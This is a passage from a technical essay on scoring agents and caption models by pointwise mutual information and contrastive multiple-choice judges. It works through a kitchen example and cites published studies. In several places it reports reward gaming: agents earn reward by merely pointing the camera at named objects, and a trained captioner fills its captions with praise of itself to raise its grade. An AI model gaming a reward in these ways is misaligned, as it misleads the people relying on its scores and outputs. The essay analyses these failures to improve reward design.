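The correction matters only when we compare scores for different instructions. The table gives the PMI, in nats, between each trajectory and each instruction in the kitchen.

| Trajectory | A: go to the counter | B: red mug in the sink | C: blue mug in the sink |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R: red mug into the sink | −1.28 | 1.20 | −2.20 |
| U: blue mug into the sink | −1.32 | −2.24 | 1.21 |
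| M: both mugs into the sink | −0.69 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| S: walk to the counter and stand there | 0.48 | −0.97 | −0.97 |
| X: hold up the red mug and never let go | −∞ | 1.39 | −∞ |

An agent that stands at the counter when told to (S under A) has a raw score of 0.81, and one that moves the red mug when told to (R under B) has 0.83. Their PMI scores are 0.48 and 1.20. The raw scores are almost equal because A had a prior probability of 0.5 and B only 0.25, but PMI measures only how much the trajectory changed that probability. When one instruction is very rare, PMI can reverse the order of the raw scores. In the earlier example, the agent with the rare instruction had a raw score of 0.09 and the agent with the common one had 0.33, but their PMI scores are 4.5 and −0.4.

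PMI also removes the advantage of common wording. Two phrasings of the same task get the same score if the trajectory raises the probability of both by the same factor.

A fixed threshold for success has the same problem, because it compares every instruction with the same number. The earlier cut-off of 0.4 passes a black screen for A but fails an agent that completes B by moving both mugs (0.38). A PMI cut-off of 0.3 nats gets both cases right, because the black screen has a PMI of zero and M has 0.41.

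The prior also matters when an agent, or a program that sets its training tasks, can choose the instruction. Before any training, the kitchen agent's average raw score is 0.71 when it receives A and 0.61 when it receives either mug instruction, so a program that maximized the raw score would keep sending the agent to the counter. The average PMI is 0.24 for A and 0.59 for the mug instructions, so a program that maximized PMI would choose the mugs.

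Researchers also compare scores across instructions when they filter recordings of many different tasks. Lyu and colleagues' system writes a new instruction for each recording of an agent using software, and they calculate the PMI between the two. Pairs that GPT-5 judged to be bad matches had clearly lower total PMI than those it judged to be good. The researchers divide the PMI among the agent's actions instead of discarding recordings below a cut-off. Each action's credit is the rise in the log-probability of the instruction once the model sees that action and its result. The credits add up to the total PMI, and actions with more credit count for more in training.

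Only the first action's credit includes the prior, because each later credit measures the rise in the instruction's probability from one step to the next. The prior can still affect the later credits, since Lyu and colleagues divide all the credits in a recording by the largest one. If the instruction is rare and the first result makes it much more probable, the first action gets a large credit and the rest shrink.

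Agents trained with these credits completed 14.2% of the tasks in Notion, a note-taking application, compared with 10.7% for agents trained with every action counted equally. All the Notion completion rates are close to multiples of 1/28, so this difference is probably a single task. The average score with partial credit rose from 61.6 to 70.1, which is somewhat better evidence that the credits helped.

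### The cost to common instructions

Because log p(i|τ) cannot exceed zero, PMI cannot exceed −log p(i). This limit is 0.69 nats for A, 1.39 for B, and 6.9 for an instruction with a prior of 0.001. Even a perfect execution of A scores lower than an ordinary success at B, and it cannot reach a success threshold of 1 nat. A program that chooses tasks by their PMI may therefore neglect common instructions, which are often the ones people most need an agent to follow.

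Lin and colleagues note that PMI tends to inflate the scores of rare texts. In one of their tests, which used shuffled captions, dividing by the prior reduced BLIP's accuracy from 99.5% to 44.5%, because scrambled sentences have tiny priors and the division greatly raises their scores. Garbled or bizarre instructions in a collection written by a model could have their scores inflated in the same way.

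PMI can still reward an agent for merely showing the objects an instruction names. In the earlier example, pointing the camera at the red mug multiplied the raw score by 20, and moving the mug only doubled it. If the judge estimates the prior from the sentence alone, these become gains of 3.0 and 0.69 nats. The same view of the mug would also add 3.0 nats to "put the red mug on the shelf" and to any other instruction that names it. The prior corrects for how common an instruction is, using one number per instruction. The judge calculates that number without the trajectory, so it can't correct for a trajectory that fits many instructions. That correction requires the judge's scores for those other instructions on the same trajectory.

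## Asking the judge to pick the instruction from a list

In a multiple-choice test, a program mixes the true instruction with K − 1 distractors, which are other instructions the agent might have received. The judge sees the agent's trajectory and all K instructions, and picks the one that best explains the trajectory. The agent scores 1 if the pick is correct and 0 if it is wrong, or its score is the probability the judge gave to the true instruction. Both scores are contrastive because they depend on how the true instruction compares with the distractors.

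Asking the judge to pick from a list can remove an advantage that PMI leaves in place, but only if the options share it. In the earlier example, pointing the camera at the red mug made every instruction that names the mug 20 times as probable. Suppose the two options are "put the red mug in the sink" and "put the red mug on the shelf", and they start out equally probable. Pointing the camera at the mug leaves the sink instruction's share of the probability at 0.5. Moving the mug into the sink then doubles the probability of the sink instruction alone, which raises its share to 0.67. If the other option is instead "go to the counter", pointing the camera at the mug is enough to raise the share to 0.95.

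*LineupRL* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses such a test to train a model to caption line charts. The caption takes the place of the trajectory, and the data series plotted in the chart takes the place of the instruction. A separate language model reads the caption and four series printed as numbers, and has to pick the series that the caption describes.

### What an ideal judge would answer

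Suppose the program draws each distractor independently from the instruction prior, p(i), and puts the true instruction at a random position in the list. How probable is it that position k holds the true instruction? For that to be so, instruction i_k must be the one behind the trajectory, and all the other entries must have come up as random draws. The weight for position k is therefore

p(i_k|τ) × (the product of p(i_j) over all the other positions j)

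Dividing every weight by the product of all K priors leaves their proportions unchanged, and it reduces each weight to p(i_k|τ) / p(i_k). The ideal probability for position k is then

P(k) = [p(i_k|τ) / p(i_k)] / [the sum of p(i_j|τ) / p(i_j) over the whole list]

The logarithm of p(i|τ) / p(i) is the PMI, so the ideal answer is a softmax over the PMI scores of the listed instructions. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, derived this for models that learn to pick the true continuation of a recording from random alternatives. Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *PromptNCE*, restated the derivation for a prompted language model.

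The prior drops out because a common instruction also turns up often as a distractor, so being common doesn't make it more likely to be the true one. By Bayes' rule, P(k) then equals p(τ|i_k) divided by the sum of p(τ|i_j) over the list. The prior does matter if the program picks distractors uniformly from a catalogue while people give some instructions more often than others. A common instruction is then more likely to be the true one, and the ideal answer gives it more weight.

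In the kitchen example, the list contains all three instructions: A (go to the counter), B (red mug in the sink) and C (blue mug in the sink). For an agent that received B and put the red mug in the sink, the ideal choice probability is 0.60 / (0.05 + 0.60 + 0.02) = 0.90. The table compares this score with the raw instruction likelihood for each trajectory.

| Trajectory | Raw likelihood of B | Three-way choice of B |
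| --- | --- | --- |
| R: red mug into the sink | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| U: blue mug into the sink | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| M: both mugs into the sink | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| S: walk to the counter and stand there | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| X: hold up the red mug and never let go | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The numbers barely change, because the only difference is that A no longer gets double weight for being twice as common. X still gets a perfect score.

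Subtracting log p(i) never changes which behaviour scores highest for a single instruction, but treating the alternatives equally can. For example, two further trajectories each have a probability of 0.2 under B. The first also occurs under A, with probability 0.1, and the second also occurs under C, with probability 0.15. The raw likelihood of B is 0.50 for the first and 0.57 for the second, but in the three-way choice they score 0.67 and 0.57, so the order reverses.

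A real judge's answer may be far from the ideal one. Van den Oord and colleagues trained their model to make this choice, which pushes its answers towards the formula, but a general-purpose language model with a prompt has had no such training. Some programs leave the list out of the prompt, calculate the probability of each instruction's text separately, and divide each probability by the total. The results still depend on the priors, so for a black screen A gets 0.67 and B gets 0.33 when they are the only options, although the ideal answer is 0.5 each. Dividing each probability by its prior first would fix this, if the priors were known.

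### The most that a list of K can measure

Adding log K to the logarithm of the choice probability gives a score of zero for a judge who guesses and the maximum, log K, for one who is certain and right. This maximum is 1.39 nats with four options and 4.16 with 64.

Averaged over many attempts, this score estimates the mutual information between instructions and trajectories, which is the average PMI and measures how much the agent's behaviour reveals about its instructions overall. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that the average score never exceeds the true mutual information, whatever scoring function the test uses. The score also can't exceed log K, where K is the number of options, so it underestimates any mutual information greater than that. The kitchen agent's behaviour carries only 0.42 nats, well below the three-option limit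 of 1.10. But if an agent had 1,000 equally common instructions and did something unmistakable for each, its behaviour would carry 6.9 nats, and a four-option test could register at most 1.39.

The score can underestimate the true information even when that information doesn't exceed the ceiling. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) calculates the score for a case where the true information is 2 bits (1.39 nats), the ceiling for four options. The score reaches at most 1.19 bits with four options, and only 1.93 bits even with 64.

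The reward flattens out as a learning agent improves. If a trajectory is 100 times as probable under the true instruction as under each of three distractors, an ideal judge gives the true instruction a probability of 0.97. If the agent improves until the factor is 1,000, the probability rises only to 0.997. An agent told to put the red mug in the sink, with "water the plant", "open the window" and "feed the cat" as distractors, may reach this plateau as soon as it picks up the mug. Carrying the mug to the sink then earns almost no extra reward. *Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly predicts that, when the true information is at least log K, training a capable enough model should bring the score close to log K within a few passes over the data.

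A longer list raises the ceiling but makes the question harder. Zhang and colleagues compared lists of four, six and eight series. Longer lists did not generally improve the captions, and some measures got worse. One test had a program use the captions to forecast the next values, and its error rose by 11% with eight series. The judge had also become less accurate, even on captions from another source, so its rewards were noisier. A reward only has to rank the agent's attempts correctly, and a shorter list may do that better because the judge can answer more reliably.

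### Turning the answer into a reward

A right-or-wrong reward is the same for a narrow win as for a certain one. In the kitchen, a judge that always picks the most probable option gives R and X the full reward for B and gives S nothing. For M, B and C are tied, so it gives the full reward about half the time. Using the probability as the reward preserves these differences, but only if the judge's probabilities are accurate. Designers can use the probability the model assigns to the token that labels each option, or ask the model to write a number for each option, as Woodrow and Piech do. Baumli and colleagues apply a threshold, which turns the probability back into a yes-or-no reward.

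Some designers subtract the probability of a lucky guess. *RL-GPT* (2024), which trains agents in the building game Minecraft, compares recent video with the true task and 31 other tasks, and gives the agent

reward = max(p − 1/32, 0)

where p is the softmax probability of the true task. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) uses the same rule with however many prompts are on the list. Without the subtraction, an agent staring at a blank wall would earn about 1/32 per step, or 31 points over 1,000 steps, so it could gain by prolonging the attempt. Cutting off negative values has a cost, because an agent that is clearly doing a different task gets the same zero as one that does nothing.

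Language models often pick an option because of its position in the list. If the true instruction always came first, a judge that always picked the first option would mark every attempt correct. Zhang and colleagues ask the question four times for each caption, with the true series in each position once, and use the fraction of correct answers as the reward. A judge that always picks the same position then gives every caption 0.25, which neither helps nor harms the captioner's training. *CapRL++* (2026), a method for training models to describe images and videos, instead shuffles the options at random each time the judge answers a question. This needs fewer calls to the judge, but each reward still depends partly on chance.

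Label probabilities are harder to use as a score when the judge reasons before answering. Once the judge has written several sentences in favour of one option, that option's label will usually have a probability close to 1, even if another run would have picked a different option. To get a graded score, the program has to run the judge several times and count how often it picks the true instruction. The extra computation may be worthwhile when the trajectory is long or the options differ in small details.

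A closed list can also give a high score to a bad attempt that fits none of its instructions. Suppose an agent given instruction B, to put the red mug in the sink, mops the floor instead. Mopping is a tenth as likely under B as it is overall, and a hundredth as likely under A and C. An ideal judge choosing among the three would give B a probability of 0.1 / 0.12 = 0.83, even though mopping is evidence against B.

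A "none of these" option can correct this. In the version by Ryu and colleagues, "none" is the right answer when every entry on the list is a random draw. If that happens as often as each of the other cases, the ideal probability of B becomes

e^PMI(B) / [1 + the sum of e^PMI over the list]

For the mopping agent this is 0.1 / 1.12, or 0.09. Ryu and colleagues show that the ordinary test determines only the ratios of the scores, and that the extra option also fixes their scale. Training models with this option improved their estimates of mutual information but not their performance on later recognition tasks. Woodrow and Piech add a similar "other" option when they prompt a language model for probabilities.

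### Agents in Minecraft and simulated homes

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the Minecraft reward in *MineDojo*. They trained a model called MineCLIP on 640,000 clips from YouTube videos of Minecraft, each paired with what the narrator was saying at the time. Training raised the similarity between a clip and its own narration and lowered it between mismatched pairs, using the loss that van den Oord and colleagues proposed. At each step of a game, MineCLIP compares the agent's last 16 frames with the wording of its task. The agent can earn a reward before it finishes the task, so it gets some guidance from the beginning.

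Fan and colleagues tested the reward on eight tasks that a program could check, such as milking a cow or fighting a zombie, and added a bonus when the agent succeeded. Averaged over the eight tasks, agents trained with the better version of MineCLIP succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 45% for agents with hand-written rewards and 7% for those with only a reward for success. Results varied widely by task. MineCLIP's agent succeeded more often than the one with the hand-written reward at hunting cows (84% against 48%), but less often at shearing sheep (12% against 52%). The researchers found no statistically significant difference between MineCLIP and the hand-written rewards, but a test on only eight tasks could miss a substantial one. Because the agents also received the bonus, these results show that the score can guide an agent towards success when something else checks for success.

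On four tasks with no programmed check, including digging a hole and laying a carpet, MineCLIP was the only source of reward and also judged which attempts succeeded. Its judgments had matched people's almost perfectly on 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at each task. This suggests that it judges ordinary attempts well, but an agent trained on its reward may find behaviour that the 200 examples do not include.

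In 2023, Baumli and colleagues removed the success bonus and the special training. As the judge, they used a version of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, and did not train it further on the agent's surroundings. In a simulated home, agents had to find objects, lift them or place them beside other objects. On a simulated Android phone, they had to open apps. The judge compared the agent's view with the true goal and with other goals from the same set of tasks. The researchers picked these other goals at random and kept them fixed throughout training so that the same view always earned the same reward. An episode ended as soon as the judge classified the goal as reached.

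As the agents learned to collect more of this reward, they also did better by the simulator's measure of success on goals they had not trained on. The judge's scores stayed somewhat higher than the true ones. The researchers saw no reward hacking, in which the judge's score keeps rising while real success falls, but they checked only as far as their training budget allowed. Ending the episode at the first success also removed one opportunity for reward hacking, since the agent could not keep collecting reward for the same view.

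Increasing the judge from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made it more accurate on recorded attempts and produced better agents. On the phone, the wording "Screenshot of [task] on Android" worked better than "Open [task]", probably because CLIP had learned from captions, which describe pictures rather than give instructions. Both goals that CLIP handles well here, having an object in view and having an app on the screen, are visible in a single image. Such goals are easy for a contrastive score because looking successful is almost the same as succeeding.

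### Language models that reveal their principles

When the agent is a language model, it can act as its own judge. It can calculate the probability of any response under each of several instructions. This gives p(τ|i) directly, which is all that is needed to make the ideal choice.

*Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea in a training method called SAMI. The instructions are constitutions, short lists of principles such as "be helpful" and "be harmless". Another model writes the principles and their opposites. For each user query, the program picks two constitutions, has the model write one response under each, and records the log-probability of each response under each constitution in a two-by-two table. Training raises the log-probabilities of the matching pairs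 relative to the mismatched ones, comparing each response across both constitutions and each constitution across both responses. This adjusts the model's probabilities directly, without using a reward from a separate judge.

GPT-4 compared responses from a Mistral 7B trained for three rounds with those from the original model, with a correction for length. It preferred the trained model 66% of the time on queries that tested helpfulness and 77% on those that tested harmlessness. It preferred the trained model to a Mistral with ordinary instruction training 54% and 57% of the time, respectively. Each set had 250 queries, so the 54% could easily be luck. On summaries, the trained model beat the original about 70% of the time but lost to the instruction-trained version slightly more often than it won. Llama 3 70B was trained on a wider range of principles, such as "talk like a pirate". It won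 63% of comparisons with its original on principles not seen in training, and 67% when it could reason before writing.

These gains took very little training. The final Mistral model was only six updates from the original, partly because Fränken and colleagues found that training for too long could produce gibberish. The objective rewards any difference that makes a response traceable to its constitution, even if a reader would not recognise it as following the principles. The researchers say the method must start with at least a weak connection between principles and behaviour, which training can then strengthen.

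Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *ENIGMA*. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on reasoning problems with an editorial principle from the Australian Broadcasting Corporation in each prompt. The main reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. They added a multiple-choice reward, which was higher when the response was more probable under its true principle than under two others. They kept this reward to about a fifth of the total. The training also included SAMI's two-way comparison and a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

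The responses remained hard to trace to their principles. The score reached about 0.1 nats out of a possible 1.10, equivalent to a typical probability of 0.37 for the true principle, compared with 0.33 from guessing. Two versions of the principle set reached almost the same score but had opposite effects on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The original model scored 38%. Training with the set that the researchers had rated as better for training raised this to 50%, while training with the other lowered it to 24%. The score was therefore a poor measure of whether the responses were truthful. The improvement also needs cautious interpretation, because one of the better model's answers was "I have no comment", which TruthfulQA counts as correct.

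On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the score rose from 14% to 21% with the better-rated principles and to 24% with the others. But replacing the multiple-choice reward with random noise, and dropping the rest of the method, still raised it to 18%. Noise can help because GRPO learns only from differences between the scores of attempts, and the tag reward alone soon gave every attempt the same score. All of these results are below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, so part of the gain may come from more answers being in a format the test could score.

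### Captions that identify what they describe

The clearest recent comparisons come from models that write captions. In *CapRL* (2025), a language model sees only an image's caption and answers multiple-choice questions about the image. The caption's reward is the model's average accuracy over several sampled questions. A large vision-language model writes the questions, and a filter removes those that can be answered from their wording or from general knowledge alone. *CapRL++* extends this to video. *Closing the Verification Loop* (2026) does the same for descriptions of sound, with four similar wrong answers and a "not given" option for each question. There, a model writes the questions from a reference description, so the reward measures how many of the reference's facts also appear in the new description.

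These tests use questions about details, whereas Zhang and colleagues have a model pick which item the caption describes. They compared the two approaches with a third, in which a language model grades the caption. All three started from the same 3-billion-parameter captioner and used the same 14-billion-parameter language model to produce the reward. Other models judged the results on two test collections, BEDTime and CaTS-Bench. The table shows how often the caption implied the content of a reference caption, and how often a model not used in training picked the right series from four.

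| Reward | BEDTime: implies reference | BEDTime: right series | CaTS-Bench: implies reference | CaTS-Bench: right series |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 30% | 55% | 35% | 75% |
| Answering questions | 29% | 45% | 30% | 60% |
| Grade from a language model | 12% | 54% | 3% | 69% |
| Picking the series from a list | 40% | 71% | 61% | 89% |

Picking from a list was the only reward that improved on the original model. The model trained with it did best at identifying the series, which is unsurprising because it was trained to do that, but it also did best on the reference captions. A program that tried to reconstruct or forecast the series from the caption alone also did better with this model's captions in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other.

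The graded captioner had learned to praise its own captions. Much of one caption was taken up by claims that it captured every detail precisely. Such claims can raise a grade, but they fit all four series equally well, so they cannot help a judge pick the right one. The question-answering reward failed because only 28% of the questions that the vision-language model wrote about the charts passed a check against the actual numbers. Models understand photographs much better than charts, so this is not strong evidence against using *CapRL* on photographs.

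Picking from a list is easier for the judge, but it still takes a capable one. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the 14-billion-parameter judge with smaller ones, the captions no longer implied more of the references than the original model's did. The captioner also earned higher rewards but wrote worse captions when the distractors were random series than when they were similar ones.

Success with captions carries over to agents only in part. A caption has done much of its job if it lets a reader find the right series, but an agent may let an observer find the right instruction before it has started on the task. Even for captions, Zhang and colleagues warn that the reward does not guarantee that every statement is true. A false detail does not lower the captioner's reward if the rest of the caption still leads the judge to the right series.

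## Estimating the prior probability of an instruction

The kitchen example gives the priors, but a real system has to estimate p(i) before it can calculate PMI. The agent's attempts at one instruction all share the same prior, so a fixed error in the estimate cancels when they are compared with each other. The error matters only for comparisons across instructions or with a fixed threshold.

An estimate of an instruction's prior probability can come from the designer's records of how often each task comes up. It can also come from the judge's probability for the instruction's text, either alone or given a short description of the setting. Other options are averaging the instruction's probability over other trajectories and prompting a language model for a number.

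### The designer's prior and the judge's prior

If a training program sends the agent to the counter (A) in half of all episodes, the prior of A for that agent is 0.5. But the judge calculates p(i|τ) using its own expectations about which sentences are likely, so dividing by 0.5 leaves those expectations in the score.

Suppose that without a trajectory, the judge gives the sentence for A a probability of 0.001 and the sentence for B, "put the red mug in the sink", 0.0001. Given a trajectory, the first probability doubles to 0.002 and the second rises tenfold to 0.001. Dividing by the designer's frequencies, 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, gives both a score of 0.004, although the trajectory is much stronger evidence for B.

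Lin and colleagues worked out how to adjust a model's caption scores when captions are more or less common in a test than in the model's training data. Dividing by a caption's training frequency removes the model's own prior, and multiplying by its test frequency adds the correct one. PMI uses only the division. The derivation assumes that each caption goes with the same kinds of pictures in both settings. For an agent, the equivalent assumption is that it behaves under each instruction as the judge expects, which is doubtful early in training.

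The judge's own prior is the probability it assigns to the instruction's wording without seeing the trajectory. But *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) reports that such estimates "vary wildly" in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Neither model had learned to assign a probability to an excerpt with nothing before it, and many of the answers they scored were very rare in web text.

A further problem is that many vision-language models expect an image. Lin and colleagues supplied random noise instead, and Chung, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *MASS*, used a black rectangle. Chung and colleagues showed a model 723 grey pictures of fruit and vegetables and compared captions such as "the tomato is gray" and "the tomato is red". On average, the raw likelihood favoured the natural colour for about a third of the 20 types, but for only one type after they subtracted the score from the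 black image.

A blank input can still carry information. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) objects that nobody had verified that supposedly empty inputs such as "N/A" are neutral. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) describe a task in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. Putting "N/A" in place of both biased the model towards "yes", apparently because the two texts matched. Similarly, a judge could take a black video as evidence for "turn off the lights", or a motionless robot as evidence for "wait here". The estimated priors of those instructions would then be too high and their PMI too low.

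### Describing the setting

Holtzman and colleagues estimated each option's prior probability by keeping only a few words of context. For "The bar closed because", with the options "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM", they divided each option's probability after the full phrase by its probability after "because" alone. GPT-3 had given "it was crowded" the higher probability, but after the division "it was 3 AM" scored higher. With the largest GPT-3 model, the method raised accuracy on a set of school science questions from 33.2% to 58.0%, and on a test of everyday reasoning from 61.0% to 66.7%.

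On another set of science questions, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. Many of the correct answers were stock phrases, so their high prior was a useful clue, and dividing by the prior removed it.

For the kitchen agent, the baseline prompt could be "A household robot received this instruction:". The prior still depends on how the designer words this description. The designer can also include the episode's first frame in both prompts. Objects visible in that frame then raise the instruction's probability with and without the rest of the trajectory, so the agent gets little credit for them. The agent can still earn credit by finding a mug that was out of view and pointing the camera at it.

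### Competition between wordings

Different wordings of one idea divide its probability, an effect Holtzman and colleagues call surface form competition. In their example, a multiple-choice question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but a language model gives much of the probability to "bathtub", which is not an option. A less sensible option with a more common wording can then get a higher probability than "whirlpool bath".

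The effect can be large even between near-identical answers. After "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20. When the sentence was reversed, so that GPT-3 scored the bar closing given each time, both log-probabilities were about −12.

The exact remedy is to add up the probabilities of every wording of the same instruction. This is rarely possible, because nobody can list every wording (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*). Dividing by the prior is a substitute that works if a wording has the same share of the task's probability with and without the trajectory.

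Careless prompts can break this condition. If the prompt with the trajectory includes sample instructions in the designer's preferred style and the baseline prompt doesn't, a wording in that style might get 50% of its task's probability under the first prompt and 5% under the baseline. This would add 2.3 nats to the wording's PMI, whatever the agent did. The two prompts should therefore differ only in the trajectory.

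Showing the judge the options directly reduces competition between alternative wordings. When Wiegreffe and colleagues did this with two worked examples in the prompt, alternative wordings could have changed at most 5% of instruction-tuned models' answers. For models that did better when they saw the options, also dividing by the prior generally reduced accuracy.

### Averaging over other trajectories

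The prior is also the average of p(i|τ′) over other trajectories τ′, weighted by how often each occurs. In the kitchen example, averaging B's scores in the last table of raw scores this way gives exactly 0.25. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) lists similar methods for text classifiers. These methods average the model's answers over random text or a batch of real inputs. Zhou and colleagues introduced the batch average to avoid the problem with "N/A".

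The choice of reference material can matter more than its quantity. When BLIP chose captions for COCO pictures, Lin and colleagues raised its accuracy from 19.7% to 46.2% by dividing each caption's probability by its average over the test pictures. Averaging over three noise images instead raised accuracy only to 24.4%. On Flickr30k, a similar collection, using noise images lowered accuracy from 34.6% to 27.8%. But on Winoground, three noise images did slightly better than 1,000 pictures from BLIP's training data. The test pictures for COCO and Flickr30k came from the collection that BLIP was searching, which may explain their advantage. The closest equivalent for an agent would be recordings from its own environment.

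A small sample of reference trajectories tends to make the PMI too high for rare instructions. Suppose one in every 100 reference trajectories fits the instruction, and the judge gives the instruction a probability of 0.9 after seeing that trajectory and 0.001 after seeing each of the others. The true average is about 0.01. A sample of ten trajectories contains no match about 90% of the time. The estimate is then 0.001, and the PMI is 2.3 nats too high. If the sample contains one match, the estimate is about 0.09 and the PMI is 2.2 nats too low. Because the first case is much more common, the PMI is 1.9 nats too high on average.

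The sample average has no bias of its own. The bias comes from taking the logarithm, which falls further for an underestimate than it rises for an overestimate of the same size. *ML-PWS* (2025), which estimates the information shared by signals such as a stimulus and the firing of neurons, gives an approximate formula:

bias in PMI ≈ variance / (2 × M × Q²)

M is the number of samples, Q is the true average, and the variance is that of a single sample. The bias is severe when Q is small because the formula divides by Q². For a common instruction that has probability 0.9 after half the reference trajectories and 0.1 after the rest, using ten samples inflates the PMI by only about 0.04 nats. The formula is accurate only for large samples, and for the rare instruction above it gives 4.0 nats instead of 1.9.

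*ML-PWS* corrects the bias by repeating the estimate with several sample sizes M, plotting the results against 1/M, and extending the line to 1/M = 0. A designer can also include the trajectory under evaluation in the average. The estimated prior is then at least p(i|τ)/M, so the PMI cannot exceed log M. *Prediction-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Design of Physical Experiments Informed by Computer Models* (2026) cautions that the error can go in either direction. If a program also estimates p(i|τ) by averaging several runs of the judge, the logarithm of that average is also too low, which lowers the PMI.

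Averaging the logarithms instead of the probabilities makes the estimate too low even with unlimited data. In the kitchen example, the average of log p(B|τ) is −2.05, which gives a prior of 0.13 instead of 0.25. Chung and colleagues considered this calculation before choosing the black image.

The average also changes during training if the reference trajectories come from the agent being trained. Suppose the kitchen judge keeps its original probabilities while the agent learns. At first the agent stands at the counter whatever the instruction, so the average probability of B is 0.095, and moving the red mug to the sink (R) would score 2.2 nats. Later the agent follows every instruction correctly, which raises the average to 0.26 and lowers R's score to 1.2 nats. With a success threshold of 1.5 nats, R would pass at the start of training but fail at the end.

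Zhou and colleagues keep a running average over batches, in which the hundredth batch gets a weight of only 1/100. This steadies the estimate when the inputs come from a fixed source, but with a learning agent it would mix current behaviour with a long history of failures. A fixed set of recordings keeps scores comparable over time, but it may contain nothing like what the agent later learns to do.

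### Asking the model for the number

Woodrow and Piech tested whether a language model can supply these probabilities as written answers. Their three datasets contain enough human judgments to calculate the true values:

- Word association: people hear a cue such as "shove" and say the first word that comes to mind. The dataset has 10,469 different responses.
- Emotions: raters label Reddit comments with any of 28 emotions.
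- Sentence pairs: 100 people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither.

The researchers compared five methods on 500 input-label pairs from each dataset, where the input corresponds to the trajectory and the label to the instruction. For Direct-PMI, they prompted for the PMI itself. For Direct-Split, they prompted separately for the label's probability given the input and for its prior. InfoNCE uses a closed list of candidate labels and takes only the probability of the true one. MarginalNCE uses the same list but divides that probability by the stated prior. PromptNCE does the same and adds an option called OTHER for labels missing from the list.

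On a closed list, a word that only 2% of people give in response to a cue can get nearly all the probability, because it may be the only sensible one of the five. With OTHER, the model can assign the word 0.02 and put the rest elsewhere. OTHER covers the unlisted labels, unlike the "none of these" option of Ryu and colleagues. An ideal answer is therefore p(i|τ) itself, which the program still has to divide by the prior.

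The table gives rank correlations with the human data, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. "Given input" is the probability of the label given the input, before any division by the base rate. The model was Claude Sonnet 4. Each list had five labels, except the lists for the sentence pairs, which had all three.

| Method | Words: given input | Words: PMI | Emotions: given input | Emotions: PMI | Sentence pairs: given input | Sentence pairs: PMI |
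| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct-PMI | – | 0.48 | – | 0.34 | – | 0.72 |
| Direct-Split | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| InfoNCE | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| MarginalNCE | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| PromptNCE | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

PromptNCE had the best estimates of a label's probability given the input, scoring 0.45, 0.27 and 0.80. It tied with the closed list on the sentence pairs, where the list contains every possible label and leaves none for OTHER to cover. Its advantage mostly disappeared in the full PMI, because the base rates were the larger source of error for words and emotions. Substituting the true base rates raised PromptNCE's score from 0.70 to 0.88 on word associations and from 0.57 to 0.65 on emotions. It made essentially no difference on the sentence pairs, whose three labels have fairly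 similar base rates.

For comparison, ranking the pairs only by how rare their labels are, without using the input, gives correlations of 0.86 for words and 0.77 for emotions. Even with the true base rates, PromptNCE was barely better than this baseline on words and worse on emotions. Likewise, a PMI score that does well across many instructions may mainly reflect how rare each instruction is.

The wording of the base-rate question had a large effect. Woodrow and Piech compared a bare question with one that included four examples from the dataset and a few label names. For words, the fuller question raised the correlation between stated and true base rates from 0.63 to 0.73 for Claude and from 0.63 to 0.81 for GPT-5.2. But in that question they also told the models that most words have a base rate between 0.00001 and 0.0001, and gave "water" and "love" as examples of very common responses.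 A designer with a new set of instructions may not have such figures.

Asking a model for the same estimate repeatedly is unlikely to help much. GPT-5.2 estimated the probability of 50 word associations ten times, and its rankings correlated at 0.86 with one another but at only about 0.43 with the truth. Averaging all ten raised the correlation with the truth to 0.44. Stated probabilities can also be exactly zero, which would make the logarithm infinite, so each zero was replaced with one in a million.

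OTHER also has weaknesses. On emotions, increasing the list from 5 to 20 labels reduced PromptNCE's correlation with the true PMI from 0.56 to 0.47. OTHER can also absorb probability from a listed instruction that has synonyms. If the judge's most likely wording is "place the red cup in the basin", it may put most of the probability on OTHER, even when the list includes "put the red mug in the sink".

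### A mutual-information score that preferred generic text

Woodrow and Piech also compared their method with GEM, which was developed to evaluate peer reviews in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024). GEM takes a candidate review and another review of the same work, and has a language model rewrite both in a uniform style. It then calculates the log-probability of the other review, token by token, with the candidate in the model's context, and subtracts the log-probability without it. The difference is the PMI between the two texts, to the extent that the model's probabilities are accurate. A variant, GEM-S, includes the work's abstract in both calculations, so that a candidate gets little credit for repeating it.

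In their own tests of GEM, Xu and colleagues replaced human reviews with superficial ones that Claude had written from the abstract alone. A GPT-4o grader scored the replacements higher than the human reviews, while GEM and GEM-S scored them lower. GEM without the rewriting step scored the two almost the same.

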